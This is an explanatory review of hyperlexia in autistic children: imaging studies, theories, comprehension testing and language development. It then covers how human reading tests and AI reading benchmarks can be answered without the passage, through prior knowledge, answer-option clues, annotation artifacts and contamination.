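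Both theories also have to explain where the child learns the correct pronunciations. Seidenberg suggests that ordinary readers partly teach themselves. A child who reads "pint" to rhyme with "mint" notices that the result is not a word they know, and tries again. This check is less useful to a child who understands few spoken words. Such a child could still learn from print paired with speech, and C.C.H. was preoccupied with song lyrics on television. Lyrics on a screen supply the spelling and the sound together, so the child can connect them without knowing the meaning.

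### A brain scan of one hyperlexic boy

Brain imaging might show whether hyperlexic readers use the same brain areas as other readers. In *The neural basis of hyperlexic reading*, Turkeltaub, Flowers and colleagues (2004) scanned a nine-year-old boy who had begun to read before he spoke and read six years ahead of his age. Slides from Georgetown University (2007), where the team worked, put his reading of real words at a 15-year-old's level. They put his reading of nonwords at nearly a 17-year-old's, so he was clearly not limited to words he had memorised.

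*The Neurobiological Basis of Reading*, by Turkeltaub, Weisberg and colleagues, describes the task, in which the boy looked at words and reported whether each contained a tall letter. He did not have to read the words, but skilled readers process words automatically whenever they see them. He did the same task with strings of invented letter shapes, and the researchers looked for brain activity that was greater for words than for the invented strings. Even a non-reader can spot a tall letter, so the task is equally easy for good and poor readers, and differences in effort should not distort the comparison.

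The researchers compared him with nine children of his age and eight children who read as well as he did. He showed more activity than both groups in the left superior temporal sulcus and the left inferior frontal gyrus, two brain areas that help readers process the sounds of words. He also showed more activity than the equally skilled readers in a visual area on the right side, which children normally use less as their reading improves. He did not differ from either group in the visual area on the left side that many researchers associate with recognising whole written words.

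Earlier researchers had proposed that hyperlexia comes either from an advantage in processing sounds on the left side of the brain or from a visual advantage on the right. This boy showed signs of both. His left frontal area was more active than other children's only in the upper part, which researchers link with sounds, and not in the lower part, which they link with meaning. That fits a reader who pronounces words better than he understands them, but sound and meaning don't divide neatly between the two parts. In the team's study of 41 typical readers, activity in the lower part was related to how quickly people could name letters, a task that requires hardly any understanding of meaning.

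Other hyperlexic children may show a different pattern. This boy read nonwords very well, unlike the child who struggled with "fwov". His sound-processing areas were unusually active, whereas other hyperlexic children have done poorly on tests of speech sounds. He was also not a clear case of reading without meaning by the time of the scan, since the Georgetown slides put his reading comprehension at a 12-year-old's level.

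Even for this boy, the scan cannot show whether unusual activity in these areas made him an early reader or years of intense reading produced the activity. The comparison groups matched him for age or reading skill but not for autism, so some of the differences may have more to do with autism than with hyperlexia.

McCabe, Cahalan and colleagues, in *Word reading in autism shows enhanced activation of dorsal visual association cortex*, give some reason to take that possibility seriously. They scanned 15 autistic and 19 non-autistic people reading words aloud. The groups read equally accurately, but the autistic readers showed more activity in a visual area on the right side of the brain. The researchers had not selected anyone for hyperlexia. This area differed from the one that stood out in the boy's scan, so the two results support each other only weakly.

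### Whether autistic perception drives the skill

Some researchers think hyperlexia begins with perception. They believe perception plays a larger and more independent role in autistic people's thinking, an idea called enhanced perceptual functioning. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2014) uses a more specific version of this idea to explain several unusual abilities, including naming a musical note without a reference note.

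*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* describes veridical mapping in two steps. First, autistic preschoolers are drawn to material with recurring, similar patterns, such as letters, numbers and musical notes, and learn its regularities without instruction. Second, they connect patterns in one sense with similarly structured patterns in another. "Light", "night" and "right" share most of their letters and sounds, so a child could match the visual pattern to the spoken one. The meanings of the three words are not similar in this way, so the child could learn to pronounce print long before understanding it.

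The proposal explains why an interest in letters is so common among autistic children, as Ostrolenk and colleagues found, and why it often comes before conversation. But there is little direct evidence for the proposal. Bouvet and colleagues base their argument on a single autistic person, FC, who has several exceptional abilities. The proposal also has to explain why most autistic children do not become hyperlexic, which Nation would attribute to ordinary differences in skills and practice.

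If hyperlexic children were exceptionally sensitive to patterns in print, they should excel at judging which letter strings could be words. Luo and Su describe studies in which six English-speaking hyperlexic children were tested on 17 pairs of invented words. One word in each pair contained letter combinations that English never uses. The children's scores were average or below their reading level. TYH was weak at the comparable task in Chinese. But these tasks require a deliberate judgement, and a child may use a pattern fluently without being able to judge it on request.

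Hyperlexia in Chinese is also hard to explain by veridical mapping, which depends on a shared structure between what the child sees and hears. Chinese characters correspond to sounds much less regularly than English spellings do, yet TYH and C.C.H. learned to read them well. Either the hints to pronunciation inside characters provide enough structure, or these boys were good at memorising pairs of characters and sounds whether or not the pairs followed a pattern.

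## What hyperlexic readers understand and how this changes with age

Many hyperlexic children understand part of what they read aloud. Comprehension takes several steps, and a child may manage one but have trouble with the next. Nation, Clarke and colleagues quote a list of what a reader must do besides recognising words: choose meanings that fit the context, group words into phrases, and connect sentences by inference. Even simple stories require inference. In "Maya looked at the sky and went back for her umbrella", the reader has to infer that Maya expects rain.

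### From single words to whole passages

In *Hyperlexia in a four-year-old boy with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, Atkin and Lorch review earlier studies of hyperlexic children whose comprehension varied widely. Some understood single written words about as well as they read them aloud, unlike JY and AD, who could read irregular words they could not define. Some understood short, literal sentences but very little of a longer text. TYH, the Cantonese-speaking boy, had trouble even with sentences.

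In other children the difficulty appears later still. In *Reading Words and Reading Minds*, Rosen (2001) studied ten children diagnosed with hyperlexia, having first noticed such children at a Washington school for pupils with learning difficulties and average or higher general ability. Rosen tested how well the ten understood words, sentences and paragraphs, and concluded that none of these was the main source of their poor reading comprehension. Their main difficulty was with pragmatic language, which means using context to work out what a speaker or writer intends. In Rosen's description, a typical child from the group recalls surface facts from a passage but looks puzzled by harder questions, and takes sarcasm for a compliment. A school like the one in Washington would be unlikely to admit a child with as little language as A., the 11-year-old who barely speaks, so these children probably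 represent only one end of the range.

Questions about a story test memory and speech as well as comprehension. Homographs such as "tear", which have one spelling but two pronunciations, test comprehension more directly. A reader needs to understand the sentence to pronounce "tear" correctly in both "a tear in her dress" and "a tear in her eye". According to *No association between autistic traits and contextual influences on eye-movements during reading*, autistic people tend to do relatively poorly on homograph tests. One explanation, known as weak central coherence, is that they process each word by itself and ignore the words around it.

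That explanation cannot hold for all autistic readers. *Reading for Comprehension in Individuals with Down Syndrome, Autism Spectrum Disorder* compared autistic readers, readers with Down syndrome and typically developing readers on ten homographs, whose meanings the three groups knew about equally well. The most informative sentences required the rarer pronunciation, which a reader who ignores context will usually miss. The autistic and typically developing readers did better when the earlier words gave a clue, but the readers with Down syndrome did not.

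### Verbal ability or autism

Differences in language ability may explain why the results for autistic readers conflict. In 1986 Snowling and Frith studied hyperlexic readers with and without autism. In one task, readers filled a gap in a sentence with one of three words. One fitted the meaning and the grammar, another fitted only the grammar, and the third fitted neither. In "The farmer fed the ___", for example, the choices might be "hens", "clouds" and "slowly". A reader who follows the grammar but not the meaning could choose "clouds".

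According to Atkin and Lorch, Snowling and Frith found that verbal ability predicted a hyperlexic child's reading comprehension better than mental age or word-reading level did. Snowling and Frith's study is also an exception to the usual finding that autistic readers do poorly with homographs. If verbal ability matters most, samples of autistic children with good language should do well on such tests, and samples with weak language should do badly.

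But "weak language" can mean different things. *ASD Is Not DLI* compared autistic children with children who have a language disorder that affects grammar. The children with the language disorder misread homographs only in sentences with complex structures such as "the girl that the boy saw", which suggests they had misunderstood the grammar. Of 15 autistic children who misread homographs, 11 did so in simple sentences too. Trouble with complex grammar cannot explain those errors, so they must involve some other difficulty with language or context.

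Rosen's results suggest that social understanding could be part of it, but direct evidence is weak. In *Child-Parent Interaction Quality Shows Opposite Relationships*, Shah, Marzoratti and colleagues (2025) filmed 45 children building a block tower with a parent. Among the autistic children, those who coordinated better with their parent also scored higher on a timed test of sentence reading. The overall link between coordination and sentence reading was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

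### The simple view in autistic readers

According to the simple view of reading, children who decode equally well but differ in reading comprehension should also differ in language comprehension. Peristeri, Frantzidis and Andreou (2024), in *Reading comprehension differences between children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, compared two groups of Greek-speaking autistic children aged about ten, one with IQ scores above 80 and the other with scores below 70. A percentile in the table is the percentage of typically developing children who would score the same or lower.

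| Measure | Intelligence above 80 (22 children) | Intelligence below 70 (16 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbal intelligence score | 93 | 62 |
| Average decoding percentile | 44th | 48th |
| Average reading comprehension percentile | 47th | 23rd |
| Children at or below the 30th percentile in reading comprehension | 7 | 9 |

The groups decoded about equally well, but the children with lower intelligence scores understood much less. They also did worse at finding two sentences with the same meaning among five, so their difficulty was not limited to long texts. The simple view predicts this pattern if the lower-scoring group had weaker language comprehension, and its low verbal scores suggest that it did. But Peristeri and colleagues did not test listening comprehension, and the group's non-verbal scores were also much lower, so the results can't separate the effect of language from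 that of general ability. A low intelligence score also does not determine how well a child will understand print, since seven of the 16 children in that group scored above the 30th percentile.

Pulliam and colleagues measured language comprehension separately, in both autistic and non-autistic children. Among children in this sample with equal decoding, those who scored one standard deviation higher in language comprehension scored about 0.61 standard deviations higher in reading comprehension, on average. Among those with equal language comprehension, the same advantage in decoding went with reading comprehension scores only 0.30 standard deviations higher, about half as much.

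The researchers also tested whether a third skill, combining sound and sight, matters for reading comprehension. They played videos in which a speaker's voice said "pa" while her lips formed "ka". Many people perceive "ta" or "ha" instead, because they combine what they hear with what they see. Children who experienced this illusion more often also had better reading comprehension, but the link almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for decoding and language comprehension. That supports the claim that other skills affect reading comprehension through these two, although the study measured everything at one time and so cannot establish causation.

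None of the relationships that Pulliam and colleagues tested differed significantly between the autistic and non-autistic children. But the autistic children had an average non-verbal intelligence score of 109 and could all follow the instructions for the illusion task, so the result may not extend to children who speak very little.

Comparing how well a child understands text and speech is the most direct way to tell whether the child has trouble with print or with language. TYH and the hyperlexic children in Healy's 1982 study also had difficulty understanding speech, which suggests their trouble was with language. More practice at reading words would probably not help them much.

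### When tests understate or overstate understanding

All these comparisons depend on the child being able and willing to do the test. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure, such as speaking, pointing or paying attention for long enough. A child who fails because of these demands gets the same score as a child who does not understand.

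A four-year-old in London, whom Atkin and Lorch call Paul, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a child does not understand a text or is just not responding to the test. Over 12 sessions, the researchers asked him to match sentences to pictures, choose missing words and match sentences to photographs of himself at play, but he did none of these tasks. He could read "I am on the slide" aloud perfectly, but he never acted on a written instruction such as "Put on your hat". Following an instruction requires no speech, so his silence alone cannot explain this. But he may not have realised that anyone expected him to do something.

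His reading aloud showed possible signs of understanding. In one text he pronounced "tear" correctly in both of its meanings, one relating to a dress and the other to an eye. In a storybook, he sometimes changed the wording but kept some of the sense, as when he read "I'm going to give you two chances" as "I want two chances". He also corrected some of his own mistakes without prompting. Atkin and Lorch think this may show understanding far beyond his measured mental age of about a year and a half, but they acknowledge that the changes could be random errors that happened to make sense.

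The homographs are weak evidence that Paul understood what he read. He read four pairs and got both pronunciations right only for "tear". A reader choosing pronunciations at random would get both right for at least one of the four pairs about two times in three. Some of his changes to the storybook also made little sense, such as "I'm going a three chance a change". He may have understood some of the text, but his reading doesn't establish that he did.

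Some children can do a task but refuse to. *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do* describes a non-verbal girl under three who had taught herself letters and numbers in French and English but would not show these skills when asked.

Tests that need no spoken answer can reveal abilities that a conversation would miss. *Visual recursion without recursive language* tested whether A. could follow recursion, in which a structure contains smaller structures of the same kind, as in the phrase "the friend of the sister of the teacher". A. watched three stages of a pattern, each adding smaller copies of the same arrangement, and touched one of two pictures to show what came next. He chose correctly in 39 of 54 trials (72 per cent), where guessing would give 50 per cent. A comparison group of 26 typically developing children aged nine and ten averaged 80 per cent.

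The difference between A. and the other children was not statistically significant, but their scores varied so much that only a large difference would have been significant. The safer conclusion is that he did better than chance. His very limited speech therefore does not show that he cannot follow nested patterns in general. It is unclear whether he can understand nested sentences, because the researchers did not test this directly.

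A second task in the same study, in which the patterns grew without gaining new levels, shows how much a scoring rule can affect a result. During the first session, A. let the first ten trials run out of time, and the researchers counted them all as wrong. He scored 16 out of 27, or 59 per cent, although he was correct on 16 of the 17 trials he answered. The strict rule was a reasonable way to avoid exaggerating his ability, but someone who saw only the 59 per cent would think he had barely done better than guessing.

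Tests can also make a child's language look better than it is. A.'s picture vocabulary score was typical of a four-year-old. But most four-year-olds hold conversations and understand complex sentences, while A. rarely says more than two-word requests such as "pink shake". The test covered the kind of word he knows best and did not measure what he finds hardest.

Recording eye movements is another way to avoid spoken answers. Readers usually slow down when a later word shows that they have misinterpreted a homograph. *No association between autistic traits and contextual influences on eye-movements during reading* describes an earlier study in which non-autistic children with poor comprehension did not slow down, apparently because they hadn't noticed their mistake. If some hyperlexic readers are similar, they may believe they have understood a text when they have not. Rosen describes one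 boy, an enthusiastic reader, in much this way.

### How reading and language change with age

Hyperlexic children's lead in word reading tends to shrink with age. Atkin and Lorch cite studies that followed hyperlexic children over several years and found that their word reading levelled off. Other children learn to read at school, and by about ten many have caught up. These changes in word reading can close the gap on their own, so a shrinking gap does not show that a hyperlexic child's comprehension has improved.

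Laurent Mottron, Alexia Ostrolenk and their colleagues propose that early reading can be an alternative route into language for autistic children. On this view, the child first learns letters and written words alone, makes little visible progress in speech for a time, and then begins to use spoken language.

Parents' accounts give the idea some support. In *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do*, parents of 14 of the 138 autistic children said their child's first spoken word was the name of a letter or a word the child had read. A quarter of the autistic children could name letters in a language that nobody used at home or in daycare, compared with 5 per cent of the typically developing children. One girl in a French-speaking family, who had learned letters and numbers from English songs, began to speak English at 18 months and stopped speaking French for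 a while at about two and a half.

These children evidently picked up words without anyone talking to them in that language, often from videos and tablets. How much they understood varied. A child can recite the alphabet or count in Spanish without understanding any Spanish sentence. Talking to family in English requires more understanding, because the child has to choose words that fit the situation. Many of the children also repeated phrases they had heard earlier, a habit called delayed echolalia. Parents reported it in 51 per cent of all the autistic children and 67 per cent of those with an intense or exclusive interest in letters. Repeating a phrase, like reading one aloud, does not require understanding it, though many specialists now regard echolalia as a step in learning to speak.

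The parents answered from memory and at a single point in time, so their accounts cannot show whether an early interest in letters led to better language. Solazzo, Kojovic and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Emergence of Specific Abilities in Young Children*, came closer to answering this by following children for a year. They scored 155 autistic children aged two to five on skills ranging from recognising nine letters to reading a sentence and following its instruction. None of the 14 children who scored in roughly the top tenth for their age could read words yet.

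These 14 children spoke better than the other autistic children, and not significantly differently from typically developing children. They did not understand speech significantly better than the other autistic children. Across the whole autistic sample, however, children with higher letter scores tended to speak and understand speech better, and this was still true when the researchers saw 129 of the children again a year later.

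Solazzo and colleagues predicted that children with higher letter scores would gain more spoken language over the year, as would be expected if letters were helping them learn it. They found no link between letter scores and progress. The children with more letter skills kept their lead but did not extend it. Part of that lead may come from the test, because naming letters requires speech. However, a year is a short time, and a study of children who cannot yet read words cannot fully test what reading might do for language.

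The results count against the worry that an interest in letters holds language back. Children with strong letter skills did not have worse language than the others, and they did not fall behind over the year. One mother in the interview study had limited her son's access to letters and numbers after a health professional told her that he should not be so focused on them while his speech was delayed.

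One small trial tried to teach meaning through print. McGill University's *Helping children with autism and hyperlexia learn to understand what they read* describes a tablet program by Macdonald, Luk and Quintin in which preschool children match written words to pictures with a parent's support. After six weeks, eight autistic children with hyperlexia had improved in both reading and listening comprehension. The gain in listening suggests that the children had learned something about language that they could use without print. But eight children are too few to show how well the program would work for others. *Visual recursion without recursive language* adds that such programs seem to improve comprehension but not speech.

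A.'s history shows that a child can start learning language from print and still not get far. He began to speak by reading captions and learned most of his vocabulary from print. At 11 he could read aloud fluently in three languages, but he still hardly spoke. The children in the interview study whose first words came from print may do much better, or some of them may progress no further than he did. To find out whether reading itself makes a difference, researchers would need to compare the progress of autistic children who read words early with that of autistic children who start with the same level of language but do not read, over several years.

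## Answering reading questions without reading the passage

Test scores can also overstate comprehension because people can sometimes answer questions about a passage without reading it. Researchers check for this by giving people or models the questions without the passages. The share they answer correctly is called the passage-free accuracy. If it is well above chance, a correct answer on the normal test is weaker evidence of reading.

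### People who never saw the passage

In the Gray Oral Reading Test, a child reads a passage of 80 to 150 words aloud, and the examiner then reads out multiple-choice questions about it. In 2006 Keenan and Betjemann tested how well people could answer these questions without the passages. People beat chance on 56 of the 65 questions, and on about 16 of them more than three-quarters of the answers were right. If a story is about a penguin and the question asks what it ate, for example, a child who knows that penguins eat fish can answer without the story.

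Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on questions that people could answer without the passage, but worse on those that required it. A test with many questions that don't require the passage can therefore miss a reading difficulty. *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess* (Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, 2008) reports that when people took the test with the passage, the best predictor of their answers was how easy each question was to answer without it, rather than how accurately they had read it.

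Tests for older readers have the same problem. In 2010 Coleman and colleagues gave 253 college students the questions from the Nelson–Denny Reading Test without its passages. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20 per cent right, but the students got 44 to 47 per cent. They did better on questions about science passages than on those about humanities passages, probably because general knowledge helps more with science.

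The longest argument has been about the SAT, the American college entrance test. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance on the reading questions without the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard in the normal test tended to be hard without the passages too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the scores depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

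While the SAT's administrators were revising the test, Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave questions like the new ones, without passages, to students at eight secondary schools. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, they compared 350 of these students with 10,000 who had taken the test normally. The students without passages beat chance but did worse than the others, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Powers and Wilson describe their students as verbally able, so the comparison may understate how much the passages would have helped them. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* later tested two forms of the revised SAT and judged more than 60 per cent of the questions flawed.

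Defenders of the SAT point to how the students found their answers. When Powers and Wilson asked them, the most common strategies, which also worked best, were choosing answers that fitted the other questions and working out the passage's main theme from the whole set of questions. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that people guessed better when a missing passage had more questions. The students were treating the questions as a text and looking for a coherent theme in them, much as they would in the passage. Freedle and Kostin concluded that the SAT reading test probably measures reading comprehension.

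In an earlier analysis, they tried to predict how hard each question was from 46 features of the passages and 19 features of the questions. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply by the SAT's critics, reports that the passage features sometimes explained more than half of the differences in difficulty, while the question features explained little. This is good evidence that the passages matter to people who have them, but it doesn't show that people need them to answer the questions.

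The critics' evidence also has a gap. A correlation between scores with and without the passages does not show that students ignored the passages when they had them, because a student with a large vocabulary and good reasoning will do well either way.

### Comprehension tests that measure different skills

Even when a child has to read the passage, comprehension tests differ in the skills they measure. Keenan, Betjemann and Olson gave 510 children aged 8 to 18 four reading comprehension tests, one of which they scored in two ways. They also tested the children's word reading (decoding) and listening comprehension. For each comprehension score, they calculated how much of the variation only decoding could explain and how much only listening comprehension could.

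| Test | What the child does | Explained only by decoding | Explained only by listening comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody | Reads a sentence silently and picks the matching picture | 34% | 5% |
| Woodcock–Johnson | Reads a sentence or two silently and supplies a missing word | 32% | 7% |
| Gray Oral | Reads a passage aloud and answers multiple-choice questions | 8% | 10% |
| Qualitative Reading Inventory, retelling | Reads a long passage aloud and retells it | 5% | 14% |
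| Qualitative Reading Inventory, questions | Reads a long passage aloud and answers in a few words | 3% | 17% |

The rest of the variation is either shared between the two skills or unexplained. In an example the researchers modelled on the Peabody test, the child reads that some patients were amazed by a giraffe in the lobby, then picks one of four pictures. The wrong pictures show parents instead of patients, or graffiti instead of a giraffe. A child who can decode "patients" and "giraffe" and knows what they mean will pick the right picture without working out who was amazed by what, because that is the same in all four.

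A hyperlexic child who knows the words could therefore do well on the Peabody test but badly at retelling a story. Two clinicians using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same child. How much Peabody scores depend on decoding also varies with the reader's skill. Decoding alone explained 48 per cent of the variation in scores among the less skilled half of the children, compared with 12 per cent among the more skilled half.

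Decoding skill explains little of the variation in Gray test scores. Keenan and colleagues attribute this to questions that children can answer without reading the passage, so it is not a strength of the test. A child who misreads half the passage loses few points if the answers are common knowledge.

### The same weakness in early machine tests

Researchers who built reading benchmarks for computers repeated the mistake. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks on altered copies of five popular benchmarks, with either the passage or the question made useless. The table compares the results with those of the same networks trained on intact copies.

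| Benchmark | Passage and question | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books (fill in a missing name) | 75% | 51% | 41% |
| Who-did-What (fill in a person's name in a news story) | 67% | 42% | 52% |
| CNN (fill in a name in a news summary) | 78% | 26% | 38% |
| SQuAD (copy the answer out of the passage; partial credit) | 79% | 4% | 15% |

The children's book questions offer ten candidate words, so random guessing would get 10 per cent right. With no usable passage, the network got half of them right. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, a simpler network did slightly better without the passage than with it. This makes sense, since the sentence around a missing preposition is usually enough to identify it.

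Even without the question, a network that saw only the passage and the candidate names chose correctly 52 per cent of the time on Who-did-What. Some names are more likely answers than others whatever the question is, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network had memorised facts about particular people. The CNN benchmark replaces names with codes, which prevents a network from using such facts. SQuAD has no list of candidates and its answers must come from the passage, so a network without the passage has almost no basis for choosing an answer.

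Benchmarks for natural language inference, a related task, had similar problems. In this task, a program receives two sentences and must classify the second as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false, given the first. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple program trained to do this using only the words and word pairs in the second sentence. Without the first sentence, the task is impossible in principle, but the program got 67 per cent right on one benchmark and about 53 per cent on another. On both, always choosing the most common answer would give 34 or 35 per cent.

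### How item writers leave clues

The program succeeded because of how people had written the sentences. The benchmarks' creators paid online workers to read a sentence, often a photo caption, and write three more: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Workers who want to finish quickly develop habits:

- For a false sentence, they often added a word such as "no", "never" or "nobody".
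- For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason. A woman selling bamboo sticks became a woman selling them to support her family.
- For a true sentence, they made the original vaguer, so that a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors".

Length was also a clue, because true sentences tended to be short and possibly true ones long. Some of the workers' habits may have come from their instructions, which gave sample answers that included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". These became typical features of the finished benchmark.

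Each sentence is a good test item by itself. The problem appears only across thousands of items, where "nobody" appears with the answer "false" so often that a program can learn the connection and skip the comparison. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it lets a program predict the right answer without having the ability being tested.

To see whether serious models relied on these shortcuts, Gururangan and colleagues divided the first benchmark into items the word-based program got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93 per cent on the easy items and 73 per cent on the hard ones, so its overall score of 86.5 per cent overstated its ability. But 73 per cent is far above chance, so the shortcuts the simple program found cannot explain all of the model's success.

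Shortcuts are hard to remove. If the creators deleted every false sentence containing "no", the word would become a sign that a sentence was not false. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the three answers instead.

Writers of multiple-choice questions leave other clues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question about whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. A model that saw only the options chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle, which was wrong.

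### What the passage adds

Suppose a reading benchmark has 100 questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 25 right. A model gets 60 right without the passages and 90 with them. The passages added 30 correct answers, three-quarters of the 40 they could have added.

A model that never looked at the passages could score 60 per cent, so only the range from 60 to 100 can show any reading. The model's score of 90 per cent is three-quarters of the way up that range, and it does not show that the model can find the answer in the passage nine times out of ten.

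Allowing for lucky guesses leads to the same answer. Let K be the number of questions that the model can work out without the passage, and suppose it guesses the rest:

K + (100 − K) / 4 = 60

K is then about 47, which leaves 53 questions that need the passage. To reach 90, the model has to find the answers to about 40 of those 53, again 75 per cent, and guess the other 13, getting about three right (47 + 40 + 3 = 90).

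Another model might also score 90 with the passages but only 30 without them. Having the passages raised its score by 60 of a possible 70 points, or 86 per cent. The two models would tie on a leaderboard, although the second model's scores are much better evidence of reading.

These sums are correct only if the passage never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If it sometimes does, the first model must have correctly answered more than 30 of the 40 questions it missed without the passage, and possibly all of them. Researchers can't work out the number from two totals, so they need each model's answers to each question.

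### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It gives a model a second way to answer without reading the passage, because it may have learned the answer along with the question.

Benchmark questions can easily end up in training data by accident, because researchers publish benchmarks online and developers collect training text from the web. Ananya reports that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs, a reading benchmark, in the training data of its 2023 model GPT-4. New benchmarks often reuse old material too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 38 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. They add that a benchmark can lose its value even if no item leaks. When developers keep choosing methods that raise a particular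 score, their models gradually become specialised in that benchmark.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data, but most developers do not release it. Benchmark creators can put a distinctive code, called a canary string, in their files and later check whether a model can reproduce it. They can also keep some questions secret or write new ones of the same kind. If a model does much worse on the new questions, contamination probably raised its score on the old ones. Bean and colleagues report significant drops of this sort on a popular set of school mathematics problems.

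In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed 14 models only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Another model judged whether the reconstruction matched the original. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. They answered the questions they could not reconstruct about as accurately as the others, which suggests that their exam scores did not depend on memory.

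That suggests contamination added little to these models' scores, though the method can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model might reconstruct a question it has never seen from distinctive options, such as four drugs for the same disease. It might also have memorized the correct option but not the question's wording. The drops on new mathematics problems show that contamination can have a larger effect elsewhere, so a result from one benchmark is weak evidence about others.

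### Passage-free accuracy in recent models

Accuracy without the passage varies widely between benchmarks. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for four small versions of OLMo, an open language model. Without the passages, they correctly answered 2 to 6 per cent of SQuAD questions, 36 to 61 per cent of BoolQ questions, and 52 to 56 per cent of questions from a later version of SQuAD.

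The higher figures mostly reflect the answer format. BoolQ questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can get about half right by guessing. The later version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage does not answer, for which the correct response is "unanswerable". The researchers had told the models that they could give this response. A model that responds "unanswerable" whenever it has no passage gets all of those questions right.

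Some benchmark creators now remove questions that models can answer without the text. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark about long case files, put all 1,604 questions to three models without the files and deleted any question that at least two models answered correctly. That removed 190 questions, or 11.8 per cent. The models were told to answer only if they were confident, so the filter probably missed some questions that a model could guess correctly.

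*OKBench* (2025) avoided the problem by generating questions from the latest news. People who tried to answer before reading the article got only 10 per cent right. With the article, all but the smallest models came close to a perfect score. Prior knowledge cannot explain much of that, so these models must have got the answers from the article, although some questions may have required little more than finding the right sentence.

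A larger share of questions that models can answer without a source can raise every model's benchmark score substantially, even if no model has improved. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, separates 1,601 such questions from 1,665 that depend on a source. Every model scored 27 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions that need no source. Some gap is inevitable given how the creators sorted the questions, but it was still about 26 points among questions at the highest difficulty level.

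Models can also use clues in multiple-choice options. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks of general and scientific knowledge. All of them scored well above chance, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 56 per cent right on a set of school science questions, most of which have four options. On a much harder graduate-level set, a few models that answered without reasoning first did almost as well without the questions as with them, so their normal scores on that set may reflect little except clues in the options.

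*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to write their own answers. When they had to finish reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their performance without options. Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested newer models and found that removing the options cut average accuracy on their medical questions from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent.

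Part of that 31-point drop has causes other than cheating. Recalling a diagnosis is harder than recognising it in a list, for doctors as well as for models. Some exam questions also make little sense without their options, because several answers would be reasonable and the options show which one the examiner meant.

### How often benchmark creators check what they measure

A passage-free test checks construct validity, or whether a benchmark measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers consider this. They searched six leading conferences for articles introducing language-model benchmarks, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and had 29 experts review the 445 that qualified.

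Only 53 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most defined the ability they wanted to measure, but other researchers would dispute almost half of those definitions. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models. Nearly every article had at least one weakness. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately on how to classify it. The review left out benchmarks that companies had released without submitting them to a conference.

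Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark requires general knowledge but is not meant to measure it, its creators test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. For a reading benchmark, accuracy without the passage provides that separate measure.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a check that compares benchmarks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate closely with one another, and less closely with scores on tests of other abilities. Keenan and colleagues' two word-reading tests had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between their Gray test and retelling task was only 0.31, although both are supposed to measure reading comprehension.

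Disagreement between two benchmarks is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is evidence that there isn't one. If the people who wrote the benchmarks had the same habits, a model that exploits those habits would do well on both.

### Knowledge, inference and shortcuts

Not everyone considers it a fault to answer correctly without the passage, and whether it is one depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Knowing that penguins eat fish is useful to a child, and readers constantly rely on such knowledge to understand what a text leaves out. A model's knowledge from its training data is useful in the same way, so a benchmark of knowledge can reasonably reward it. But users of a reading benchmark want to know how the model will handle a contract or a medical record that it has never seen, and answers drawn from prior knowledge are poor evidence of that.

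Balepur and colleagues add that models often use reasonable methods to reach the answer. They classified 180 written explanations from three models that answered science questions from the options alone. The models sometimes used shallow clues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed at the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it answered wrongly. Students in Powers and Wilson's study had done something similar with the SAT.

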